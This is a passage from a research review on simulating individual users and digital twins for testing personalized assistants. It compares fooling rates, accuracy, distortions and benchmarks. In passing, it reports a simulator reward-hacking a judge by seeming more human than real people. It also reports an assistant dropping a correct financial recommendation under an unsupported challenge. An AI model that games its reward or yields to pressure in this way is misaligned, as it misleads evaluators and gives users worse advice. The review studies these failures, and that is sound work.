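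In PALATE, by contrast, starting from the assistant worked better than starting from the base model when the 35-billion-weight model was trained with LoRA. Simulators that started from the assistant had a fooling rate of 0.467, compared with 0.363 for those that started from the base model. With a second judge, the rates were 0.551 and 0.450. With a 4-billion-weight model, simulators that started from the base model did equally well or slightly better.

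This conflict may be less serious than it looks. The PALATE comparison used only 80 messages from two people, so its gap of 0.10 could be due to chance. The two studies also used different measures. A model scores well on perplexity by giving some probability to everything a person might say, including the odd things, but it can achieve a high fooling rate by writing one plausible message. The amount of data could matter too. UserLM had about a million examples of how users behave. A PALATE simulator had about 800, so it may have helped to start with a model that could already follow an instruction to imitate a particular user. For Ruth, with perhaps a few hundred messages, researchers should probably try both.

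Another option is to combine the two, as in Kang's proposed "tandem models", where an instruction-tuned model supervises a base model as it writes the user's messages. A third option, similar to what Naous and colleagues suggest, is to start from a population-wide user model and add a LoRA for Ruth.

### Rewards for plausibility and for meaning

All the fine-tuning so far rewards a model for predicting the exact message the person wrote. But Ruth could have replied to the same answer in many ways, and this training doesn't reward a simulator for giving high probability to one of the others. Two newer methods replace this target using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several messages, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

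Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, build the fooling test into the training. The judge sees the user's earlier messages, the real reply and the simulated one, and gives a score *s* from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human's) to 7 (the simulated one is). The reward is

reward = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

A simulated message that the judge can't tell from the real one scores 4 and receives a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all receive 0.67. In early experiments without this cap, the simulator learned to seem more human than the real people, a form of reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure).

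Wang and colleagues used one model for all users, with a sample of each user's past messages and a summary of their traits in the prompt. They recruited 360 people to judge it on users it hadn't seen in training. On chats with AI assistants, the judges mistook the simulator's message for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for plain fine-tuning and 50% for a version rewarded for matching the content of the real reply. On Reddit comments, the rates were 50%, 41% and 52%, respectively.

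On chats, human judges could not reliably tell real messages from those written by a simulator with plain fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was usually better than the human judges at spotting the real message. A fooling rate therefore depends on who is judging, and figures from different studies aren't comparable. The human judges were also strangers to the user, and people who know the user, such as Ruth's colleagues, might be much harder to fool.

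Simulated messages can pass as the user's without matching what the user actually said. On chats, the simulators trained on the Turing reward scored around 4.3 out of 7, slightly past the point where the judge can't tell simulated messages from real ones, yet at least one version scored only 4.7% for similarity to what the person had said. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, since a user's next question is often unpredictable. But rewarding similar content did little to make messages pass as the user's, so sounding like a person and predicting what they will say seem to be partly separate abilities.

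Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, tested simulators on six collections of real writing, including news comments, book reviews and chats with assistants. A judge scored how well each simulated response matched the main points of the real one. After plain fine-tuning, the model copied people's tone but often gave the opposite opinion. It averaged 6.5 out of 100, lower than the 9.5 it scored without fine-tuning.

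Their alternative first asks the model to guess what the person believes, wants, values and feels, where they stand on the matter, and how they usually express themselves. A judge checks these guesses against the real response, and training rewards accurate guesses as well as accurate responses. The average score rose to 13.2 out of 100, which is still low. Across the six collections, the gain over the best alternative for each averaged 16.3%.

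Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to answer a Reddit post and then compare their answer with three simulated ones. The new method's answer was the most similar for 41.4% of them, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the two alternatives. The paper gives two different figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share who found the new method's answers mostly similar or nearly identical to their own. The simulator had a little information about these participants, who had first answered some questions about their values and style. The comparison didn't include plain fine-tuning, so it can't confirm that people see the reversed opinions the judge detected.

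If plain fine-tuning does the same to Ruth's messages, her simulator might complain in her exact words about a reply she would have liked, and a style check would not detect the error.

### Learning to describe the user

Researchers can train a model to write better user descriptions for a simulator instead of training the simulator itself. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's description into the task in the current conversation and the user's general behavior, such as adding requirements one at a time. A simulator follows the description, and a judge compares its output with the real conversation and lists what the description missed. The model then revises the description and is trained to write the improved version on its first attempt.

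The trained writer, UserRepGen-4B, has only 4 billion weights. On 700 conversations, simulators using its descriptions scored 4.95 out of 10 for resemblance to the real user, compared with 3.90 for simulators using GPT-5.5's descriptions. However, each description came from the same conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce, so the scores don't show whether a description drawn from Ruth's old conversations would help with new ones.

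The researchers tested this on 147 people with at least two conversations each. They kept the task description fixed and varied the behavior description, in effect running a swap control on the simulator:

- With no behavior description, the simulator did worst.
- A description of a random other person helped a lot.
- A description of the right person, taken from a different conversation, helped modestly more.
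- A description taken from the conversation itself was far ahead of all of these.

Most of what carried over to a new task was therefore how to behave like a user in general, and a small but real part was specific to the person. In another test, a model had to pick which of four conversations came from the same person as a given one. It was right 51% of the time using UserRepGen-4B's descriptions and 44% of the time using the full conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. The test covered 147 people, so the gap between 51% and 44% amounts to about ten people.

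One conversation is very little data, and Ruth has a month of conversations. But these results suggest a check that any per-person simulator should have to pass. Ruth's simulator should predict her new messages better than Martin's simulator does. If it doesn't, it has probably learned what housing lawyers write, or what users write in general.

### Simulators that also rate the reply

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) combines the simulator and the judge, which PALATE keeps separate. Before writing each message, the simulator produces a private thought about the assistant's last reply, a rating from 1 to 5, and a note on whether it will criticize, praise or do neither. It then bases the message on that assessment, so a simulated user who is unhappy but too busy to say so can privately give a low rating and still send a neutral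 message.

Real users seldom say what they think of a reply. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label about 239,000 user messages from WildChat, and it found criticism in 14%, praise in just over 1%, and neither in the other 85%. If Ruth is similar, a month of her messages contains a fair number of complaints but almost no direct evidence of which replies she liked.

Gemini also estimated the training ratings from the conversations, so the simulators learned from one model's estimates of how users felt. The researchers therefore also tested them on 909 conversations in which people had rated the assistant themselves. The simulators' ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the real ones, depending on model size. Prompted simulators had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.34, and for the largest model the difference between the prompted and trained simulators could be due to chance. These simulators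 represent users in general and have no information about the individual, so personal taste may explain some of the remaining difference between simulated and real ratings.

Training for ratings slightly conflicted with training for realism. The version that produced only a rating before each message was best at criticizing when real users did, but its messages were the least realistic. Adding the thoughts and notes made the messages more realistic but the criticism a little less well timed.

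A version for Ruth could replace Gemini's guesses with her own ratings. PALATE's volunteers each gave about 1,000 ratings, which is a lot to ask of a busy lawyer. Starting from the population-wide version might reduce the number she would need to give, though Naous, Boutilier and colleagues did not try this.

### What imitation tests can show about preferences

An imitation test is useful for ruling out simulators. If simulated Ruth writes long, polite paragraphs and thanks the assistant every time, when the real Ruth does not, the assistant misses the practice it would get with her, and what it learns is unlikely to carry over to her. Most prompted simulators fail this test, while fine-tuned ones come much closer to passing.

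Passing is much weaker evidence about preferences, because most messages don't express any. Suppose Ruth criticizes the assistant in 14% of her messages, the rate measured in WildChat using Gemini, and a simulator imitates her perfectly except that it never criticizes. The judge has to guess on 86% of the pairs. Even if it is always right on the other 14%, the fooling rate is 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43, which is close to the ideal of 0.5 and far above the 0.242 of PALATE's prompted simulator with a profile. But an assistant could talk to this simulator for a month without learning anything Ruth dislikes.

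A simulator that criticizes 14% of the time but at random would be even harder to catch, because each complaint might look plausible by itself. The assistant would then learn preferences that Ruth doesn't have.

Researchers can use the same data to test whether the simulator has learned Ruth's preferences without requiring it to match her wording. They can replay her held-out conversations and check whether the simulator objects to the replies she objected to and accepts the others. They can also take pairs of replies where she picked one, show the simulator each reply twenty times, and count how often it objects. If it has learned something about her preferences, it should object more often to the reply she rejected.

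Both tests still require Ruth to have reacted or made a choice. If her messages don't show what she thought, researchers will have to ask her.

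## Digital twins compared with the people they copy

Researchers test a digital twin by asking it and the person it copies the same new questions. The questions mostly concern opinions, personality and decisions, so the results apply only indirectly to a simulated user judging an assistant's replies. But these results are probably the best evidence so far on whether a language model can predict an individual.

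### A two-hour interview and a retest

The best-known study is by Park, Zou and colleagues, first posted in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and replaced in November 2026 by a much revised version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on topics ranging from their childhoods to their views on current issues. The participants then filled in standard surveys and played economic games for real money, and repeated both two weeks later. Each twin was a general-purpose model given one person's transcript in its prompt and told to imitate that person.

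The main test uses 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. A twin is right when it picks the same option as the person. The participants themselves picked the same option 79.5% of the time after two weeks, and Park and colleagues use this figure to define

normalized accuracy = (twin's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier answers)

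The 2024 version reported a normalized accuracy of 0.85 for twins built from interviews. The revised version leaves out 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview and reports 0.83 for the same model, GPT-4o. Accuracy reaches 0.92 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the person's other survey answers added to the interview.

A normalized accuracy of zero would mean getting every question wrong, so 0.92 does not mean "92% of the way to a perfect copy". Giving everyone the sample's most common answer, which takes no knowledge of the individual, matches people 59.3% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of about 0.75. The last column below rescales the results so that the most common answer counts as 0% and the person's own consistency as 100%.

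| Source of the prediction | Agreement with the person | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 5% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Twin with the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

On this scale, a twin given only someone's age, sex, race and politics scores near zero at predicting their answers, and the best twin scores two-thirds of the maximum. That is a good result, but less impressive than it looks when reported as 0.92.

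The twins did not need much of the interview. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, agreement fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's way of talking, agreement fell to 68.7%, so style hardly helped the twins predict opinions. The researchers estimated that the interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being in full-time education probably has no supervisor at work. Few facts about Ruth's life would let a model infer that she wants the statute first.

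The twins did worse at predicting people's choices in economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with both interviews and surveys missed by 0.29 on average. Twins with only demographic facts missed by 0.27, and guessing the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Hours of interviews about people's lives and values therefore didn't help predict what they did with real money, so Ruth's descriptions of herself may not help predict her choices either.

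### The same people, 164 new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) is a public dataset for building digital twins. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, collected over four surveys that took each person an average of 2.42 hours in total. In early tests, the twins were 72% accurate, or 88% after normalizing. But those tests included no comparison with simpler twins, and they used well-known experiments that the model's training data may have included.

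In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) fixed both problems. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news story and how they felt about hiring by algorithm. Each person's twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with all of that person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters.

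Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between person and twin) / (length of the scale)

On a 1-to-7 scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one step out of six, so its accuracy is 0.833. Peng and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers too.

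| Twin | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty prompt | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person improved accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no information about them. The improvement over giving it fourteen demographic facts was 0.002, which could easily be chance. The correlation rose more clearly but stayed low, at 0.197, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people (0.197²). Even with no information about the person, the correlation was above zero, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model responded to the wording.

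### How a twin can be accurate and know nothing about the person

Suppose 100 people rate an assistant's reply from 1 to 7. Sixty give it a 5, twenty a 4 and twenty a 6. A twin that always answers 5 is off by 0.4 points on average. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − 0.4/6, or 0.93, even though its answers don't show who gave a 4 and who gave a 6.

Adding real information about individuals can also leave accuracy unchanged. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only the demographics might predict 3 for both, so each is one point off. Twins given the full data might predict 3 and 5, which are still one point off but put the two people in the right order. Something similar happened with the real answers to that question: the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full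 data, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.892 to 0.907.

A high correlation doesn't always show that a twin captures what distinguishes one person from another. Peng and colleagues correlate twins' answers to a single question with those of the people they copy, across many people, whereas Park and colleagues' personality test correlates each twin's scores with its person's across five traits. On the personality test, twins given only demographic facts got 0.73, probably because most people share a similar profile and rate themselves as, say, more agreeable than neurotic. Twins given the interview and surveys got 0.86, so the personal data added only 0.13.

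Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used six models to build twins from Toubia's dataset and tested them on 17 tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and correlations within a person were medium to large. But correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

The same problem arises when a simulated Ruth chooses between two replies. Suppose the real Ruth picks the reply that most users would pick on 70 of 100 pairs. A simulator that always picks the majority's choice then agrees with her 70% of the time. A second simulator that matches her on those 70 pairs and on 10 of the other 30 agrees with her 80% of the time. The two scores are fairly close, but only the second simulator has learned anything about Ruth. Researchers should therefore report agreement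 on the 30 pairs where she differs from the majority as well as on all 100. Reporting only the 30 is not enough, because a simulator that always disagreed with the majority would get a perfect score on them.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues went on to look for patterns in the twins' errors. They found five:

- The twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average a twin was 0.252 of the scale away from its person but only 0.175 away from the model with an empty prompt.
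- They leaned on stereotypes. A twin with full data was closer still, at 0.132, to a twin with only demographic facts. In a study of hidden fees, for example, the twins of liberals exaggerated how much liberals support regulation.
- They fit some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.
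- They had opinions of their own. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins trusted other people more, accepted hiring algorithms more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
- They were too rational and too well informed. They answered factual questions almost perfectly and picked the answers that a textbook would recommend.

Some of these differences would do more harm than others in a test of an assistant. If simulated Ruth shares the twins' favorable view of technology, she may forgive an assistant for things that would annoy the real Ruth. If she has all of the underlying model's legal knowledge, she won't notice when a reply skips a step that the real Ruth needed. And if all simulated users resemble the same underlying model, an assistant that has learned from one of them will seem to suit the rest. The swap control would then show little personal learning even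 in an assistant capable of it.

The twins' excess rationality did not extend to famous experiments. People tend to keep whichever option is already selected, which psychologists call a default effect. Peng and colleagues tested for it with a well-known scenario about organ donation and a less familiar one about green energy. The human participants showed the effect only for energy, and the twins showed it only for organ donation. The model probably learned the published result of the organ donation experiment in training and reproduced it.

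Zhang and Ma saw similar behavior. In one of their tasks, people see a high or low number and then guess how many countries there are in Africa. The number usually pulls people's guesses towards it, but three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 92% of the time. In a question about a vaccine with side effects, about 45% of people typically refuse, but the five models with reported figures refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. The human sample showed 16 such effects, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the most, but it was not the most accurate model.

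### Predicting a change of mind

A twin can do well on questions close to its data and fail on new ones. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HugAgent* with 54 people, on the subjects of healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. A chatbot asked each person 8 to 20 questions about their reasoning. The researchers then tested models on 1,742 items of two types. Some asked about the person's current beliefs, such as whether more accurate technology would make them more or less supportive of cameras. The others introduced a new circumstance, such as the authorities keeping footage for only two days and checking it only after a problem. The model then had to predict where the person would now stand on a scale from 1 to 10 and how much each of their reasons would count. On these items, Li and colleagues accepted any prediction within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a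 five-point scale.

| Source of the prediction | Current beliefs | New circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The person, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

For current beliefs, the best system closed 62% of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency when retested. For new circumstances, a different system did best, but it closed only 38% of the gap. None of the systems was newer than late 2025. Only 13 people were retested, so the true consistency figure could be several points higher or lower.

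Most errors in predicting how a view would change came from failing to predict that it would change at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether someone's view had changed only 49% of the time, but right about the direction of the change 89% of the time. Adding more of the interview transcript seemed to help a little with predicting current beliefs, but it changed accuracy on new circumstances by no more than one percentage point.

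Li and colleagues also ran swap controls. GPT-4o predicted 63.1% of a person's responses to new circumstances when given that person's own interview on the same subject. With somebody else's interview it predicted 39.3%, about the same as with demographic facts alone. This gap is weaker evidence of individual information than it looks, because always giving the most common answer would have scored 58.2%, although that comparison is a little unfair because the model never saw how the other participants answered. With the person's own interview on a different subject, the model predicted 44.6%, so most of the useful information in an interview about cameras, for example, didn't help it predict the same person's view of zoning.

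A test of an assistant depends on this kind of prediction. Ruth's data contain her reactions to replies she has already seen. A better assistant will write replies unlike those, perhaps a flowchart of an eviction procedure instead of four paragraphs, and the simulator has to predict her reaction without data on what she thinks of flowcharts. Its predictions also have to change as she does. She might dislike the flowcharts in the first week and rely on them by the fourth. A simulator that adapts too slowly would keep rejecting them, and the test would favor an assistant that memorized her early complaints over one that found something better. The problem grows as the test gets longer and as the assistant differs more from the ones she has used before.

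### From answering questions to judging for someone

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) was an early study of whether a model given a description of a user can predict which option that user would prefer, which is closer to what the test requires. Researchers had already begun to score personalized systems this way. Dong and colleagues compared the model's choices with the users' own and found low and inconsistent agreement. Results improved when they had the model state how certain it was. Across all cases, the model did about as well as human judges who were also guessing someone else's preferences, and it did better than them on the cases where it was most certain.

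The models in that study are now old, but the comparison with human guessers is still useful. If a stranger who reads Ruth's description can't tell which reply she would like, the description may be too thin for a better model to help much. Keeping only the confident verdicts also has a drawback, because a judge is likely to be most certain where nearly everyone would agree, and those cases contain the least information about Ruth. Before relying on a confidence threshold, researchers should check how often the average-user model also gets the cases that pass it right.

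### Better data, better models, and averages

Park and colleagues have written the most direct reply to the criticism of twins. They ran several of Peng and colleagues' checks on their own participants and found that rich data reduced the distortions. Twins with only demographic facts agreed with an empty-prompt twin 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time, as expected from the funhouse study. Twins with the interview and surveys agreed with the empty-prompt twin 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The accuracy gap between people with different levels of education shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer data closed about half of the gap between the demographic twins and real people. Only the twins' excessive rationality in the economic games did not improve. Three of the researchers, including Park, have since co-founded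 Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

How closely the data matched the questions probably explains much of why hundreds of answers helped so much in one study and so little in the other. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family, which the interview covers at length, and the survey twins could read the person's answers to neighboring questions from the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked about topics such as luxury goods and news headlines, but their data was mostly personality scales and reasoning puzzles.

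Peng and colleagues have some evidence that their data limited the twins' accuracy. They trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method that involves no language model, on the same personal data plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers still stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no one's answers to that question, matched XGBoost trained on about 180 people. By that comparison, the language model used the data rather well, but the data didn't contain much about how people would respond.

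Better models seem to help less than better data. Park and colleagues report results for both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same people and questions. The newer model raised the agreement of twins built from interviews and surveys from 68.3% to 72.8%, but it also raised the agreement of demographic twins from 56.2% to 60.4%. The interviews and surveys therefore added 12.1 points with the old model and 12.4 with the new one. The newer model was better at predicting how Americans answer in general, but hardly any better at using information about a particular person. This is one pair of models on one survey, and gains are harder to make near the ceiling. However, Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none produced clearly better twins than GPT-4.1.

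Defenders can also point out that many uses only need averages. A company that wants to know how its customers will react to a new feature doesn't need each twin to match its own person. But the averages in the funhouse study were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying only about ten people. With richer data, Park and colleagues reduced the error to 0.16, which by the same arithmetic is like surveying about 40. Their twins also exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments, typically by a factor of about five, but ranked the effects by size almost correctly. If that pattern held for assistants, simulated users would exaggerate the differences between assistants but still rank them mostly correctly. That might be good enough for a question about users in general, but it would not show whether an assistant had learned what Ruth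 likes.

### How much of this applies to fine-tuned simulators

Nearly all of these twins are made by prompting a model. Three experiments used fine-tuning, but each trained one model on many people and then described the individual in the prompt. None trained a separate model on each person's own words.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Toubia's dataset. The fine-tuned model did not beat ordinary GPT-4.1, which had the highest correlation of all the versions they tried (0.232) once they turned off most of the randomness in its answers. They also built twins on Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict human decisions. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Centaur's training data contained 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT. Peng and colleagues suggest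 that the older underlying model or the unfamiliar question format may explain this, so the result is weak evidence against fine-tuning itself.

Park and colleagues had more success by training LoRA add-ons for an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers, then testing it on the other participants. Agreement on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% without training to 75.2%, higher than the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 achieved from a prompt. The distortions also shrank further. The same model trained with only demographic facts about each person reached 62.2%, so the gain depended on rich data about the individual. But the training data included other people's answers to the test questions, so the model could learn, for instance, that people who give a certain answer about churches tend to give a certain answer about schools. It would not have this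 help with a new question, and Park and colleagues caution that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

The limits of the data should apply to fine-tuned simulators as much as to prompted ones. If Ruth's messages don't show whether she would like a flowchart, fine-tuning a model on them won't help. Fine-tuned simulators also need to be compared with baselines, since they too can score well by giving the answers an average person would.

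The pull towards the underlying model's own answers is harder to predict. The fooling rates in PALATE suggest that per-person training changes how a model writes. But in the tests by Wu and colleagues, plain fine-tuning made a model sound more like people while matching what they meant less often, so a model can move away from its original answers without getting closer to the person's. Ruth's data do have an advantage over most of the twins' data, because her reactions to an assistant's replies are the kind of thing the test needs to predict. A personality questionnaire is much less similar to a choice between two explanations of a notice to quit.

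A fairly small experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would give one model a person's past ratings in the prompt, in a LoRA add-on, or in both, and then compare how well these three versions and an average-user model predict that person's later ratings. Some of those later ratings should be of a chatbot the person had never used before. PALATE's volunteers have already supplied enough ratings for a first attempt, but they would still have to rate a chatbot new to them.

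## Tests in which the experimenter sets the user's preferences

Fine-tuning a simulation of a specific person takes a lot of that person's data, and the simulation may still be wrong about them. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing a user and choosing that user's preferences. They hide the preferences from the assistant, let it learn from the invented user's choices or messages, and check whether it has inferred the preferences correctly. Because the researchers chose the preferences, they already know the right answers and don't need ratings from a real person.

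### Users made from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, build their users out of reward models, which are models that score replies roughly as human raters would. The researchers collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, had eight strong language models of the time answer each one, and had ten reward models score every answer. A user is then just a set of ten weights that add up to 1. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, the user's score is

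score(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁ · RM₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂ · RM₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*₁₀ · RM₁₀(*x*, *y*)

where RM₁ is the first reward model's score and *w*₁ is how much this user cares about it. The user prefers whichever reply scores highest. Here is an invented example with only two reward models:

| Reply | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | User A (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | User B (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
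| Short | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Detailed | 5 | 7 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

User A prefers the short reply and user B prefers the detailed one. Any user who gives the first reward model more than 4/7 of the weight prefers the short reply, so each choice narrows down the possible weights. A method that works out the weights can predict all of the user's choices.

Zollo and colleagues draw each user's weights on the reward models at random, and a setting controls how mixed the weights are. At one extreme, each user is nearly a copy of a single reward model, and at the other, all users have about the same tastes. At settings that made users more varied, a majority of 1,000 users preferred the same one of the eight replies on only about half of the prompts. When the researchers prompted one reward model to score replies as each of 500 written personas, a majority preferred the same reply on nearly 90% of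 prompts. This may be a weak version of persona prompting, since reward models are not built to play roles.

The formula also limits which users can be simulated. A weighted average can't rank a reply higher than another if all ten reward models score it lower. If all ten lower a reply's score for lacking an introduction, no set of weights will produce Ruth, who wants introductions dropped. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users faithfully represent real people. They compare the data set to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that included telling apart 120 breeds of dog. That task was unrealistic, but progress on it still carried over to real uses.

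One of their experiments shows that a swap control is needed even when the experimenter knows the user's preferences exactly. They gave a small chatbot up to five examples of replies that a user had liked, and its replies then scored better with that user. But its scores also improved when the examples were the user's least favorite replies, falsely labeled as favorites. All the examples came from stronger models, so the chatbot could improve just by imitating them.

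### How much there is to learn

How much personalization can help depends on how much users disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, a follow-up to their work on personalized judges, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight learning methods on three data sets. The last column of the table below shows how often the majority's choice matches an individual user's, as a range across users.

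| Data set | Users | Pairs on which any user disagrees | Majority's agreement with each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 invented | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 people rating summaries | 49% | 81–87% |

Dong and colleagues define the "room for personalization" as the gap between a non-personalized model's performance and the user's consistency. P-SOUPS gives its users opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style, which leaves more than 40 points of room. The five real people mostly agreed with one another. If human consistency is at most about 90%, as Dong and colleagues suggest, learning these people's individual tastes could add only 3 to 9 points.

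The best and worst methods differed by up to 36% where users strongly disagreed, but nearly all methods did about equally well on the human summaries, the only data set with real people in it. That data set therefore gave the least evidence that personalization helps. Personal taste probably matters less in choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post than between two explanations of an eviction notice, but a method's success on P-SOUPS is still a poor guide to how much it would help Ruth.

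Invented users of this kind also never contradict themselves, which makes them much easier to learn from. A user who always picks the shorter of two otherwise equal replies reveals the preference in one choice. If Ruth picks the shorter one 80% of the time, the assistant needs to see seven such choices and go with the majority to be right about 97% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that the best method for newcomers needed between 30 and 300 choices to get close to the accuracy of models trained on a user's full data. Those newcomers were PersonalLLM's perfectly consistent users, so real people would probably need to make more choices.

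Learning an individual's preferences can also make a model worse at other things. Training on P-SOUPS or PersonalLLM users lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, while training on the human summaries hardly changed them. Extreme invented preferences may exaggerate the drop, but it is still a good reason to check whether an assistant has become worse at other tasks when measuring how well it has learned a user's preferences.

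### Users written as descriptions

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 fictional Americans, each described as a particular person rather than by ten weights. They took details such as age and income from individual census records, added personality traits, values and quirks, and had GPT-4 remove contradictions and fill in missing details. To create preferences, they had GPT-4 answer a question without a persona, then rewrite the answer to suit a given persona. They based the answer key on the assumption that the persona always prefers the rewritten answer.

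This key is less certain than PersonalLLM's because it depends on GPT-4's predictions of what a given person would like. When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time, but GPT-4 had also done the rewriting. Castricato and colleagues also had 80 people imitate 20 of the personas. Their agreement with GPT-4 was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people and GPT-4 seem to interpret the descriptions similarly. But nobody in the study chose according to their own preferences, so it can't show that a real person who fits a description would make the same choices.

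Since the key always marks the rewritten answer as right, an assistant could score well by learning to spot rewritten answers, without learning the user's preferences. Pairing each rewritten answer with one rewritten for a different persona would prevent this.

Famous people's preferences are at least partly on record. For *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 choose 50 famous people who differ on subjects such as diet and politics, write questions for them, and judge which replies each would prefer. Human annotators agreed with 78% of GPT-4's labels. The researchers expect the labels to be consistent but don't claim that they match the real people's preferences. The labels are also more plausible for preferences that are public, such as a politician's views on health care, than for those that usually aren't, such as whether she wants her assistant to skip the introduction.

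The data set does allow an unusual test of whether a model can put someone's preferences into words. Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, read replies that a person had preferred and wrote a description of that person. On a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, its descriptions scored 0.23 against a reference description of the right person and 0.22 against one of a random other person. GPT-4's scored 0.29 and 0.26. Word overlap is a crude measure, but by this standard neither model had worked out much about the individual.

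*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an easier skill, meeting a need once the user has expressed it. Several simulated users bring the same task to the assistant, each following a persona card that the assistant can't see. The 806 tasks range from medical consultations to travel planning, and the researchers score how well the assistant does the task separately from how well it meets the user's needs. Among 20 current models, Claude Opus 5.5 came first on tasks and fifth on needs, while GPT-6 Astra came third on tasks and first on needs. In coding, 43.8% of the conversations that produced a working program left at least one need partly or wholly unmet.

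GPT models took the top four places on needs. The main grader, GPT-6 Luna, is also one of the 20 models, so this lead needs checking with a grader from another company.

Meeting every need can also make the advice worse. In one finance task, a client challenged Astra's recommendation without offering new facts. Astra withdrew it, and its score on the experts' rubric fell from 64.8 to 53.4, but it got full credit for meeting the client's needs. On the same question, 16 of the 17 answers that the rubric had favored were withdrawn after the challenge. Ruth would not want an assistant that gave up a correct citation because she sounded doubtful. PersonaChatBench also stops at the end of each conversation, so it can't test whether an assistant would remember her needs the next day.

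### Learning over repeated sessions

Benchmarks that do test memory differ mainly in how plainly the user reveals the preferences. In MultiSessionCollab, simulated users spell out their preferences, so the assistant mainly has to take good notes. Mehri and colleagues found that an assistant with their memory system did about as well as one that received the three preferences at the start. It sometimes did better, apparently because its notes also recorded when each preference applied and how to satisfy it. Mem0, an existing memory system, helped less. It tended to save facts about the problems instead of how the user liked to be helped. The human participants noticed limits that the simulation had missed. They found that learned preferences worked less well than ones they restated, and that personalization was weaker when the sessions mixed coding, writing and math.

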